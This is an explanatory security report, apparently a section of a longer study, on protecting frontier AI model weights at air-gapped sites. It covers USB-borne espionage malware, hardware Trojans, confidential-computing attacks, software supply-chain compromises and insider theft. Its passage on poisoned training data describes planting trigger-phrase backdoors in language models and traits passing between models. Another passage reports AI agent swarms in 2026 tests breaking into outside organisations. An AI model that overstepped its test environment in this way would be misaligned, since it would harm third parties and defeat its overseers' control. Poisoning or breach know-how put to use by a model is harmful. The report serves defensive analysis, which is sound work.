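RAND reports that data stolen from air-gapped networks typically leaves on USB drives. A drive holds far more than any of the laboratory channels could send in a year, and staff at many isolated sites carry drives in and out for work. An operator with a limited budget should therefore control removable drives before paying for shielded racks.

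## How have attackers got into air-gapped systems?

Attackers have got into air-gapped systems many times, usually by putting malicious software on a USB drive that someone carried across the gap. The best-known victims are the US military and an Iranian uranium plant. Other publicly known victims include an embassy and a European government body. Nearly all of these attackers wanted documents, and one wanted to break machinery. A thief who wanted a frontier model could get in the same way but would need a way to move much more data out.

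### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In 2008, malicious software called agent.btz infected networks of the US Department of Defense, including classified ones with no connection to the internet. According to RAND, it came from a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Once on a military computer, agent.btz copied itself to other drives, and staff spread it further during their ordinary work.

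It was a spying tool, but how much information it sent out is not publicly known. The clean-up reportedly took more than a year, and the military banned USB drives for much of that time. According to RAND, the incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's computer network operations. Some experts blame Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Others are not convinced, according to a survey of such tools by the Slovak security company ESET (2021).

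If RAND's account is right, the attackers needed only a curious person and a computer that accepted any drive. They didn't have to recruit an insider or know who would pick up the drive. RAND also mentions several cases in which USB sticks or similar devices infected US nuclear power plants.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the machines while showing their operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread far beyond the plant. Outside analysts estimate that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Press reports attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially confirmed it.

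Getting the software into Natanz took a great deal of preparation. RAND cites reporting by Yahoo News that the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant. He allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The attackers had already broken into five of the plant's suppliers. These details rest on press reports, but the evidence for the software's quality is firmer because researchers could examine the code, which used at least four zero-days.

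The air gap at Natanz failed, but it made the attack much harder. A single email with a malicious attachment might have been enough to compromise an ordinary internet-connected plant. The Natanz attackers needed cover businesses, access to suppliers, a person on site and a stock of rare software flaws. Few organisations could assemble all of that, so the case is good evidence that an air gap deters weaker attackers, but not that it stops the strongest.

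### Tools built to spy on isolated networks

ESET surveyed 17 sets of malicious software, found over 15 years, that attackers designed to work across an air gap. All 17 used USB drives to carry data in or out. ESET found no confirmed or suspected case of their using a covert physical signal such as sound or radio. All were for espionage, although at least one, presumably Stuxnet, could also carry out sabotage.

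Most of the tools rely on someone unknowingly carrying them into the isolated network on a USB drive. The attacker first infects an internet-connected office computer, often by email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the software hides a copy of itself on the drive. When the same person later uses the drive on the isolated network, the copy runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. The next time the drive is plugged into the office computer, the software there sends the files to the attacker.

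A smaller group of tools uses no internet-connected computer. ESET concludes that these attacks had an operator or collaborator physically present, who prepared the drive, used it on the isolated machine and took it away. Better email security would not help against these attacks, since the attacker never uses the victim's ordinary network.

About half the tools can only send data out. With these, the attacker has to decide in advance which files to look for and can't change the instructions if the guess is wrong. The other tools can also receive commands, though usually only simple ones, such as a request for files whose names match a pattern. Even after a successful break-in, the attacker works slowly and with little information, because all commands and data have to wait for someone to carry a drive.

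Over three-quarters of the tools abused Windows shortcuts or the feature that runs a program when someone inserts a drive. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over a decade. Late patching is dangerous even at an isolated site, because a drive can carry an attack on an old flaw to a machine that has never been online. All the tools ran on Windows, whereas most AI training machines run Linux, so an attacker could not reuse the tools there unchanged. However, a state could write new ones for Linux.

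ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two later campaigns by the spying group GoldenJackal. From at least August 2019, the group targeted isolated systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. Between May 2022 and March 2024, it used a new, modular set of tools against a government organisation in a European Union country. Both times, it aimed to steal confidential data, and its tools also travelled on USB drives. The Record's *State-backed ‘GoldenJackal’ hackers deploy new tools against government entities* reports that researchers suspect the group's members speak Russian but have not tied it to any country.

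Researchers identified the embassy attack only when they analysed the tools from the later attack, so it became public about five years after it began. The embassy and the government body were much smaller targets than an AGI project. If a spy group built two separate toolsets to read diplomatic papers, states would presumably invest far more in reaching a leading AI developer.

### What the public count leaves out

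The toolsets in ESET's survey, plus two used by GoldenJackal, total 19. All of them relied on removable drives, and none used exotic signals. Someone had to carry the drive in every case, though most carriers probably didn't know what was on it. Attacks on suppliers were important in the reported Stuxnet operation, but they are harder to count because a victim who finds an infected drive often can't tell where the infection started.

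These numbers cover only the attacks that someone discovered. Security companies learn about new threats largely from reports that their products send back over the internet, and an air-gapped machine sends none. ESET says this delays discovery, and several of the tools in its survey ran for years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and ESET never found a working copy of any of those three.

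The method of counting also favours USB drives, because ESET included only malicious software with a way of communicating across the gap. That leaves out attacks that used no such software, such as a spy listening to a machine's natural emanations or an employee copying files onto a disk and walking out. The CIA's operation against the Egyptian cipher machine, for example, would not have counted.

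The known attacks are strong evidence that USB drives work, but the lack of any known attack using covert signals doesn't rule out that a modest number have happened. If spies had carried out ten such attacks, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be known today would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With 20 attacks, it would still be 12%.

It is also uncertain whether attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems. Four of the 17 tools came to light in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek took as proof that they were. But researchers might equally have become better at finding such tools, or one discovery might have helped them recognise the next.

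### RAND's estimate of the odds

For its 2024 study, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed through each of the 38 routes to model weights. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in bands of 20 percentage points. The table compares "digital access to air-gapped networks" with three related routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
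| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, including emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaving infected portable devices for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary state operation (OC4) thus has a 20% to 40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network, compared with a better than 80% chance of finding and using a zero-day. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) has a 60% to 80% chance of getting into an air-gapped network. An air gap seems to make a large difference against most states and a much smaller one against the few most capable.

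Each score represents the chance that one operation succeeds against one target. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security (SL1) plus the defence being scored. The 4 for OC5 therefore applies to an air gap around an otherwise ordinary network. A site that also posted guards, inspected drives and accepted only signed code should be harder to breach, but RAND gives no score for that combination.

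An attack also counts as a success if it directly brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he still has much to do. Suppose he has a 70% chance of entering the network, then a 50% chance of reaching the weights, then a 20% chance of getting them out unnoticed. His overall chance is 7%. The 50% and 20% are invented, but they show why a score of 4 for entry doesn't mean that the weights are more likely than not to be stolen.

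Attackers can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. RAND writes that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts and 83% in five. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a rule that stopped the first infected drive would probably stop the second.

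The scores also take into account the attacker's willingness to go ahead despite the cost and the risk of getting caught, so some of the low scores may reflect caution as well as inability. A state that believed a rival was close to AGI might accept risks that it would not take for an ordinary company's files, and its chances could therefore be higher than RAND's general estimate.

RAND's experts disagreed more about air-gapped networks, physical access and spies than about ordinary hacking, and more about strong attackers than weak ones. The 4 is a rough average of widely varying views. The figures date from 2024, and RAND warned that some attacks might become much more or less feasible.

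US intelligence staff were once more optimistic. In a leak, The Intercept obtained and published a page from Intellipedia, a wiki that US intelligence agencies share. *Air Gapped Network Threats* (2019) says that an attack on an air-gapped system would need a physical break-in, a compromised supplier or a trusted insider, who might not realise what he was doing. The best attack would combine several of these, for example an insider who inserted a device that someone could later trigger from a distance. The page describes such an attack as unlikely to succeed because so many parts had to work.

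The two views are closer than they look because the wiki's contributors were judging a complicated attack from start to finish, whereas RAND's score covers any entry that helps an attacker. Neither view suggests an OC5 attacker would have to rely on this route. RAND gives an OC4 attacker a 60% to 80% chance of success through bribery and more than 80% through the equipment and services a company uses, and an air gap does little to stop either.

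### Getting in and getting the weights out

Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back or receiving further instructions, because its designers had already learned what equipment the plant used and how to break it. A saboteur can collect this information beforehand from suppliers, former staff or published documents, and then needs to get the malware inside only once.

A similar attack on an AI site might introduce small errors into a training run while the monitoring screens continued to show normal progress. Engineers could lose months before noticing that the model was worse than it should be, and might then blame their own methods. The operator could check for tampering by repeating short parts of the run on separate machines, with independently installed software, and comparing the results. This takes extra computing time, but it is dangerous to rely on readings from a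 system that an attacker may control, as the Natanz attack showed.

To steal data, an attacker must also get it out of the site. Documents are small, so the drives that carried the spying tools in could carry the stolen files out. Suppose an attacker can hide 1 gigabyte on a drive each time it leaves the site without anyone noticing the missing space. One trip could carry a key, a 10-megabyte code archive or thousands of documents. A 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights would take 2,000 trips, or about 38 years at one trip a week. With 16-fold compression, it would take 125 trips, or nearly two and a half years.

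The USB cases are therefore much better precedents for stealing algorithmic insights than for stealing weights. They also suggest a cheap defence, which is to keep every drive that enters the site there until it is destroyed. Most of the tools in ESET's survey needed the same drive to return to an infected office computer, and this rule would prevent that. To take approved results out, staff would write them to new drives on a separate machine. An attacker would then have to compromise that machine or find a person willing to carry the data out.

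### Isolation that exists only on paper

Malware has entered some supposedly isolated networks through connections that their operators didn't know about. Intellipedia reports that viruses infected computers on classified US military networks in August 2003 and again in March and August 2004, apparently through unauthorised connections to the internet. The viruses spread to any computer they could reach, rather than targeting classified systems.

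People can also create a connection on purpose. In a 2004 exercise, US Air Force personnel playing the attackers used fake credentials to enter the opposing side's headquarters. They installed a device that joined two physically separate networks, so that they could get in later from the internet. RAND describes a subtler version, in which an attacker deliberately disrupts an important service and waits for staff to bypass the rules while rushing to repair it. Engineers at an AI site would face similar pressure if a stalled training run were costing millions of dollars a day.

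Organisations also weaken their own isolation over time. Intellipedia's contributors wrote that true air gaps were becoming rare as agencies replaced hand-carried transfers with guards, filtering devices that automatically pass approved data between networks. More recently, *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the security training organisation SANS, warns in its executive summary that many supposedly isolated systems now have partial connections, often without the controls to manage them. That warning may benefit the sponsor, but it fits the military's experience.

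AI developers had the same problem in 2026, when test environments they had believed were isolated turned out to be only partly separated. In July, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

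These incidents are evidence that capable staff can be wrong about whether an environment has a link to the outside. They don't show software crossing a true air gap, because if an agent could reach an outside system without anyone carrying data, there must have been a link of some kind. Agents also make such mistakes more serious. A forgotten connection on an ordinary network may go unused for months, but a large group of agents looking for ways to complete a task may find it within hours.

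An operator therefore has to test the isolation continually. Classified networks already run automatic checks for contact with the internet, and RAND also recommends that, at SL4, staff and automated tools try to steal the weights. If a stray connection stays open for an hour, a test that runs once a day at a random time has about a 4% chance of catching it. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief would need 17 minutes to send out a 125-gigabyte compressed model. At a site without an output cap, the tests would therefore have to run every few minutes and automatically cut any connection they find.

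## Can the supply of hardware, software and data be secured as well?

An air gap does not stop an attacker from tampering with chips, cables, software libraries or training text before they reach the isolated site, and all of these come from outside. An operator can reduce this danger by choosing suppliers carefully and checking deliveries. But no company can make everything it needs, probably no state can either, and the available tests would miss a skilful change to an advanced chip.

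### Where the parts come from

An accelerator begins as a design file. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Other firms build the chips into servers, connect them and supply the power and cooling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the accelerator supply chain as highly concentrated.

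The table shows how much each step depends on a few firms. The shares are 2025 estimates by the market researchers TrendForce, Counterpoint and Wood Mackenzie, or by the suppliers themselves, and they change from quarter to quarter.

| Step | Leading firms | Main countries | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States | Nvidia sells most accelerators on the open market |
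| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only commercial supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 70% of foundry revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | South Korea, United States | 62%, 21% and 17% of shipments in mid-2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC packages most leading accelerators |
| AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Foxconn claims about 40% |
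| Network gear | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista; Innolight for optical modules | United States, China | Several suppliers, but Chinese firms lead in optical modules |
| Server-management chips and firmware | ASPEED, AMI | Taiwan, United States | ASPEED claims about 70% of the chips |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric | Japan, Germany, South Korea | Imports meet about 80% of US demand |
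| Cooling and power controls | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Siemens | United States, France, Germany | Many suppliers, with parts from many countries |

A supplier or its government can stop deliveries, or somebody can tamper with them. For an American developer, the dependence on Taiwan shown in the table is mainly a risk of stopped deliveries, because a blockade would cut off new chips, though a site that already had its accelerators could keep running until they wore out.

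Electrical transformers are another possible bottleneck. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one in the United States at about two and a half years in 2025. A saboteur who destroyed a site's transformers could therefore stop training for much longer than one who broke some servers, unless the operator had spares. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines how shortages of transformers and similar equipment could limit the power available for AI by 2030.

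IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and considers parts made in China especially risky. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the purpose of the devices is unknown. A hidden radio in a battery cabinet could let an outsider switch off part of a site's power. The radio could leak data only if the cabinet were also connected to the protected computers, so an operator should keep the control systems for power and cooling on a separate network.

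### What a hardware backdoor could do behind an air gap

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip or circuit board. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, backdoor insertion and information extraction among the possible effects of a Trojan in an accelerator. Without an outside link, a Trojan can't send the weights directly to its maker, but it can still do harm in at least three ways.

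A tampered chip can sabotage the work. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or design supplier that alters the circuits for multiplying and adding numbers so that they wear out early. The chip passes its factory tests and begins to make errors months later. Engineers might not suspect an attack, because ordinary chips make errors too. Guo and Tomlinson call such errors silent data corruption and write that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests.

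A Trojan can also weaken encryption. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described how a foundry could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors in a random number generator so that its output looked random but had only about 32 unpredictable bits. A key made from that output would have about 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would find the right one within about four seconds. A thief who stole one of the site's encrypted drives could then read it without getting the key from anyone inside.

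The third use is to help an insider. A technician with few privileges might run an innocent-looking program that made the chip ignore its access rules. He could then read keys or weights that the software was supposed to keep from him, but he would still have to get them out of the building.

Many Trojans would stay inactive until they received a trigger, such as a rare sequence of numbers. An attacker who can't reach the site could hide the trigger in a dataset or software update and wait for staff to carry it in. The timing would be uncertain, but a state that had spent years on the operation could accept the delay.

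There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry hiding a Trojan in a commercial chip. Tampering during delivery is better documented. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described US National Security Agency staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on to their targets. Interception is more selective than altering a chip at the factory, which might affect thousands of other customers' machines and even the attacker's own.

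### What inspection can and cannot detect

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes the best public test of chip inspection, by a German and Belgian team. The researchers changed the design files of four finished chips so that the chips no longer matched them in 40 places, as if a factory had secretly altered the chips. A second group, who did not know where the differences were, ground the chips down, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the files.

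They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres (nm). The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks designers use to build a chip. That rate is low for a small chip, but it would produce more than 3 million false alarms on an accelerator with 10 billion cells.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalyzed the same images with improved software, which detected every one of the original changes. But it also found pairs of cells that look identical in the images and do different things, usually because one inverts the signal that the other passes on. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 40 nm and 90 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none.

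To show what an attacker could do with these lookalikes, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version was enough to make the processor run every program as if it had the highest privileges. They simulated this chip rather than manufacturing it, and the backdoor was always on, so anyone who tested the access rules thoroughly might notice it. A Trojan activated by a trigger would need more swaps. The defence is fairly easy, because a designer can find the lookalike pairs in advance and avoid using them. But it works only if the designer does this, and the attacker may have other methods. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything.

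Leading accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nm, and modern chips can contain tens of billions of gates. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, call existing methods of detecting Trojans impractical at that scale. They train a model to recognise suspicious connections, and its workload grows only in proportion to the number of connections. Because the model checks the design, it could catch a Trojan in a circuit bought from another company but not one that a foundry added later.

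A buyer can also compare a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically reveal only Trojans larger than about one ten-thousandth of the design. If that limit still held, a Trojan of 20 million transistors could escape detection in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, which has 208 billion. Dorschel's backdoor changed only two cells. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) therefore proposes power measurements as a cheap first screen to choose which chips to examine fully in a laboratory.

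That examination destroys the chip, so an operator can examine only a sample. If an attacker had altered every chip in a delivery, examining one would be enough, provided the laboratory could recognise the change. If the attacker had altered 1% of the chips, the operator would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 a chip, that sample would cost $9 million in hardware alone. If the attacker had altered only ten chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one.

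Sampling therefore works reasonably well against a dishonest factory but poorly against someone who tampers with a few boxes in transit. The operator could address the second risk by collecting the chips from the factory under guard, or by buying them through a third party to hide their destination.

Checks during manufacture could eventually reduce the need to destroy chips. At a workshop described in NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), an IBM engineer presented a way to detect tampering without destroying the chip, using data the factory already collects. The customer would still have to trust the factory's data.

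### The SL5 Standard's answers

Thiergart and colleagues ask the operator to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the security features work, for example that the chip refuses unsigned firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the chip). They can't rule out a hidden way to bypass those features. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical parts, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

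The draft also requires a diverse supply base where feasible. Buying encryption devices from two different makers is easy enough. Buying two brands of accelerator is harder, because researchers would have to adapt their software to both. It would also help less if TSMC made the chips for both brands. The operator is supposed to pass its security requirements down to its suppliers' suppliers and to investigate even the fourth and fifth tiers. A large customer might manage this, but a mid-sized company may have trouble getting an answer even from the second tier.

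Accelerators in the Weight Enclaves must have tamper protection, which might erase secrets when somebody opens the chip, and must accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Thiergart and colleagues treat signed firmware as essential, because firmware implements the other protections and an attacker who replaced it could switch them off. A signature offers no protection if the attacker works for the manufacturer or has stolen its signing key.

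Baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the small processors that administrators use to manage servers, are also a concern. They run even when the server is off and can install firmware and change how the machine starts. Nvidia's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. At an air-gapped site, nobody can reach a BMC from the internet, but malware brought in on a drive could infect one and remain after staff wiped the disks. The draft's firmware rule covers accelerators and leaves startup checks for other components to existing standards.

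Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. They also don't know whether accelerators with the features they want will be available in time.

This makes it important to have some protections that don't rely on the accelerators. One is the hardware that caps an enclave's output. Its job is simple, so a trusted manufacturer could build it from older, larger chips that are easier to inspect. RAND's design for secure inference sites similarly uses small, purpose-built components with as few features as possible. If the cap worked, even an accelerator with a backdoor could not send the full weights out quickly.

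### Confidential computing

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read whatever is in memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, the trusted execution environment, and keeps the data encrypted everywhere else. The chip also produces a signed statement of what software it is running, called an attestation. The owner of the weights can check this statement before releasing the key that decrypts them.

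An isolated site could use confidential computing to protect the weights from its own administrators and from malicious software on the servers. Based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for AI security work, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

Current products fall short of what the SL5 draft requires. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and check its code. An attacker who compromises that processor may therefore be able to bypass the accelerator's protection too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory, so that it can block access even if the server is compromised.

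Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor. It also makes the accelerator check that operations arrive in an approved order, which would stop an attacker from combining harmless steps into a harmful sequence. Another option is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify those. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it means more work for the site's engineers.

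Physical attacks are a more basic problem. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published several attacks in which they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. One device cost about $50 to build, and the equipment for others cost less than $1,000. The most far-reaching attack, TEE.fail, worked on current Intel and AMD systems. It extracted the keys used for attestation from Intel systems but not from AMD systems, where it recovered signing keys from software running in the protected area. An attacker with Intel's attestation keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the technology to resist physical attacks.

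These attacks require physical access to the machine, so a hacker abroad can't carry them out, but a technician, a delivery driver or an employee at a server factory might be able to. At an air-gapped site, confidential computing is most useful against insiders, some of whom can touch the hardware. The site therefore also needs guards, locked racks and the two-person rule to protect the chips that confidential computing relies on to secure the weights.

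### Software as part of the supply chain

Attacks on software suppliers are cheaper than attacks on chips and much better documented. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to train models. Somebody published a malicious package under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a component that PyTorch's test versions needed. For about five days, people who installed those versions received the malicious package, which collected files and system information and sent them to an outside server.

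That last step would have failed at an air-gapped site. But the package could still have deleted files or altered calculations, and its author could have written it to hide stolen data on outgoing drives.

The attacker in the 2024 xz case was more patient. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, before adding a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer discovered it about five weeks after its release because logins had become half a second slower.

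The two cases suggest that an isolated site should wait before importing new software. A 30-day delay would have kept out torchtriton, and a 60-day delay would have kept out both. During the delay, users elsewhere would in effect test the software for the site. Urgent security fixes would still need their faster route, and an attacker could try to disguise malicious code as one of them.

Models can also carry malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. Some file formats can run a program as soon as someone opens the model. A site can avoid this by accepting only formats that store just numbers, although the numbers may still encode a backdoor.

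### Poisoned training data

GCSCC (2026), a cybersecurity research centre at Oxford, includes data flows in its definition of the AI supply chain. This definition suits an AGI site, because its model is trained on text by millions of strangers, some of whom may have written it for models to learn from.

An attacker needs little text to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it did in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much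 clean text as the smallest.

Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the text. If the same number were enough for a frontier model trained on 20 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, only one document in 80 million would be poisoned. A team that read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

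The result may not extend that far, because the models were much smaller than frontier models and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Teaching a model to sabotage code or leak a key might take many more examples, and later training might remove the backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, though this need not be expensive. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of two popular image collections for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collections still pointed to.

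Text generated by other models is also a risk. In a July 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered out anything suspicious. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A developer that uses its own models to write training data for their successors meets that condition, so a backdoor could conceivably pass from one generation to the next inside the air gap.

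No later work appears to have found a reliable way to detect poisoned text. An operator can at least make poisoning harder by using text collected before the project became an obvious target. It can also keep exact records of what each model was trained on, so that it can retrain without a source that turns out to be bad.

A backdoored model needs someone to supply the trigger. An outsider can't type it into a model at an isolated site as he could with a public chatbot. He would have to rely on an insider or plant the phrase in a research paper or code library that the site was likely to import. An air gap is therefore a partial defence against backdoors. It gives no such protection against poisoning that simply makes the model worse, because that needs no trigger.

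### What a company, the United States and China could each obtain

A mid-sized company has to buy what the market offers. Thiergart and colleagues advise operators to talk to chip makers while a new accelerator is still being designed, but Nvidia has little reason to change a chip for a customer that buys a tiny share of its output. Even engineers from Google and Microsoft said at the NIST workshop that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but "can't do it alone". A smaller company would depend mostly on the checks that these large buyers demand, and could add random purchases, guarded deliveries and simple boundary devices of its own.

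The United States can do better for some parts. Its Trusted Foundry programme approves chip suppliers for sensitive government work. Private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to help with only some components. The programme would suit encryption devices and output limiters better than accelerators. TSMC has begun making Blackwell chips in Arizona, but when it showed the first wafer in October 2025, it still had to send the chips to Taiwan for packaging.

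The US government could also use its buying power. In recommendations that NIST (2026) released in September, participants in a hardware security workshop favoured procurement requirements, industry consortia and components that buyers can verify. IAPS wants governments to find out which data centre parts come from China and shift production elsewhere. Both approaches would take years, and the first step would only establish what a site depends on.

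China can avoid American accelerators by using Huawei's Ascend chips, but each chip performs worse. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power but used nearly four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for each calculation. A country with plenty of electricity can accept that. Researchers would also have to move their code to Huawei's less mature software, which hinders training a model more than running a finished one.

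These chips were not entirely Chinese either. In October 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since announced its own high-bandwidth memory, but China's chip factories still use lithography machines they bought from ASML.

### Could any state build the whole chain alone?

No state can secure the supply of hardware, software and data for frontier AI today. The United States designs the best accelerators but can't make an EUV machine. The Netherlands assembles those machines, with mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources developed in California. Taiwan makes the chips but depends on foreign machines and on specialised chemicals, many from Japan.

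China is trying hardest to replace the whole supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China might have a fully domestic supply chain for advanced chips early in the next decade, but the most advanced chips will have improved by then.

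A state could use older chips in larger numbers. This would take more electricity and floor space, and more machines would mean more failures. The state would be better protected against an embargo and against risks from foreign factories, which may matter a great deal to a government that expects a conflict. It would gain much less protection against tampering by its own people. In Dorschel's scenario, one person with access to the design files before production starts is enough for an attack, without help from a hostile government or a corrupt foundry.

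## Can the people inside be trusted, and can their ideas be contained?

Spies can try to break into thousands of employees' accounts at an ordinary company without leaving their own country. They can't reach an air-gapped site over a network, so they have to recruit, deceive or threaten someone who works there. Isolation also creates new targets for them, such as the couriers who carry drives, the reviewers who decide which files may cross the boundary, and the custodians who hold the keys.

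RAND estimated in 2024 that an ordinary state operation is much more likely to succeed through bribery than by getting into an air-gapped network, so a state facing such a network would probably target the developer's staff.

### Two thefts by trusted staff

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. MI5, Britain's security service, had reports of his communist past but cleared him anyway, and the United States accepted the British clearance when he moved there in late 1943.

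From August 1944, Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, where the scientists lived behind guarded fences and censors read their mail. He took his information out in person, meeting a courier in Massachusetts and Santa Fe during 1945 and giving him a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from old Soviet telegrams that same year, about eight years after he began spying. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

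Los Alamos was isolated from the outside world, but its scientists could talk fairly freely with one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on free discussion because it would solve problems faster. The scientists tested a bomb little more than two years after the laboratory opened, but this openness also let Fuchs learn much more than his own calculations required.

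Google, which had conventional computer security, hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

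Google caught Ding making a separate upload in December 2023. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Its investigators found the earlier uploads only then, about 19 months after the first one.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages covering the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. At 3 kilobytes a page, the text alone would take up about 6 megabytes, so an output limit designed to protect model weights would hardly have slowed him down.

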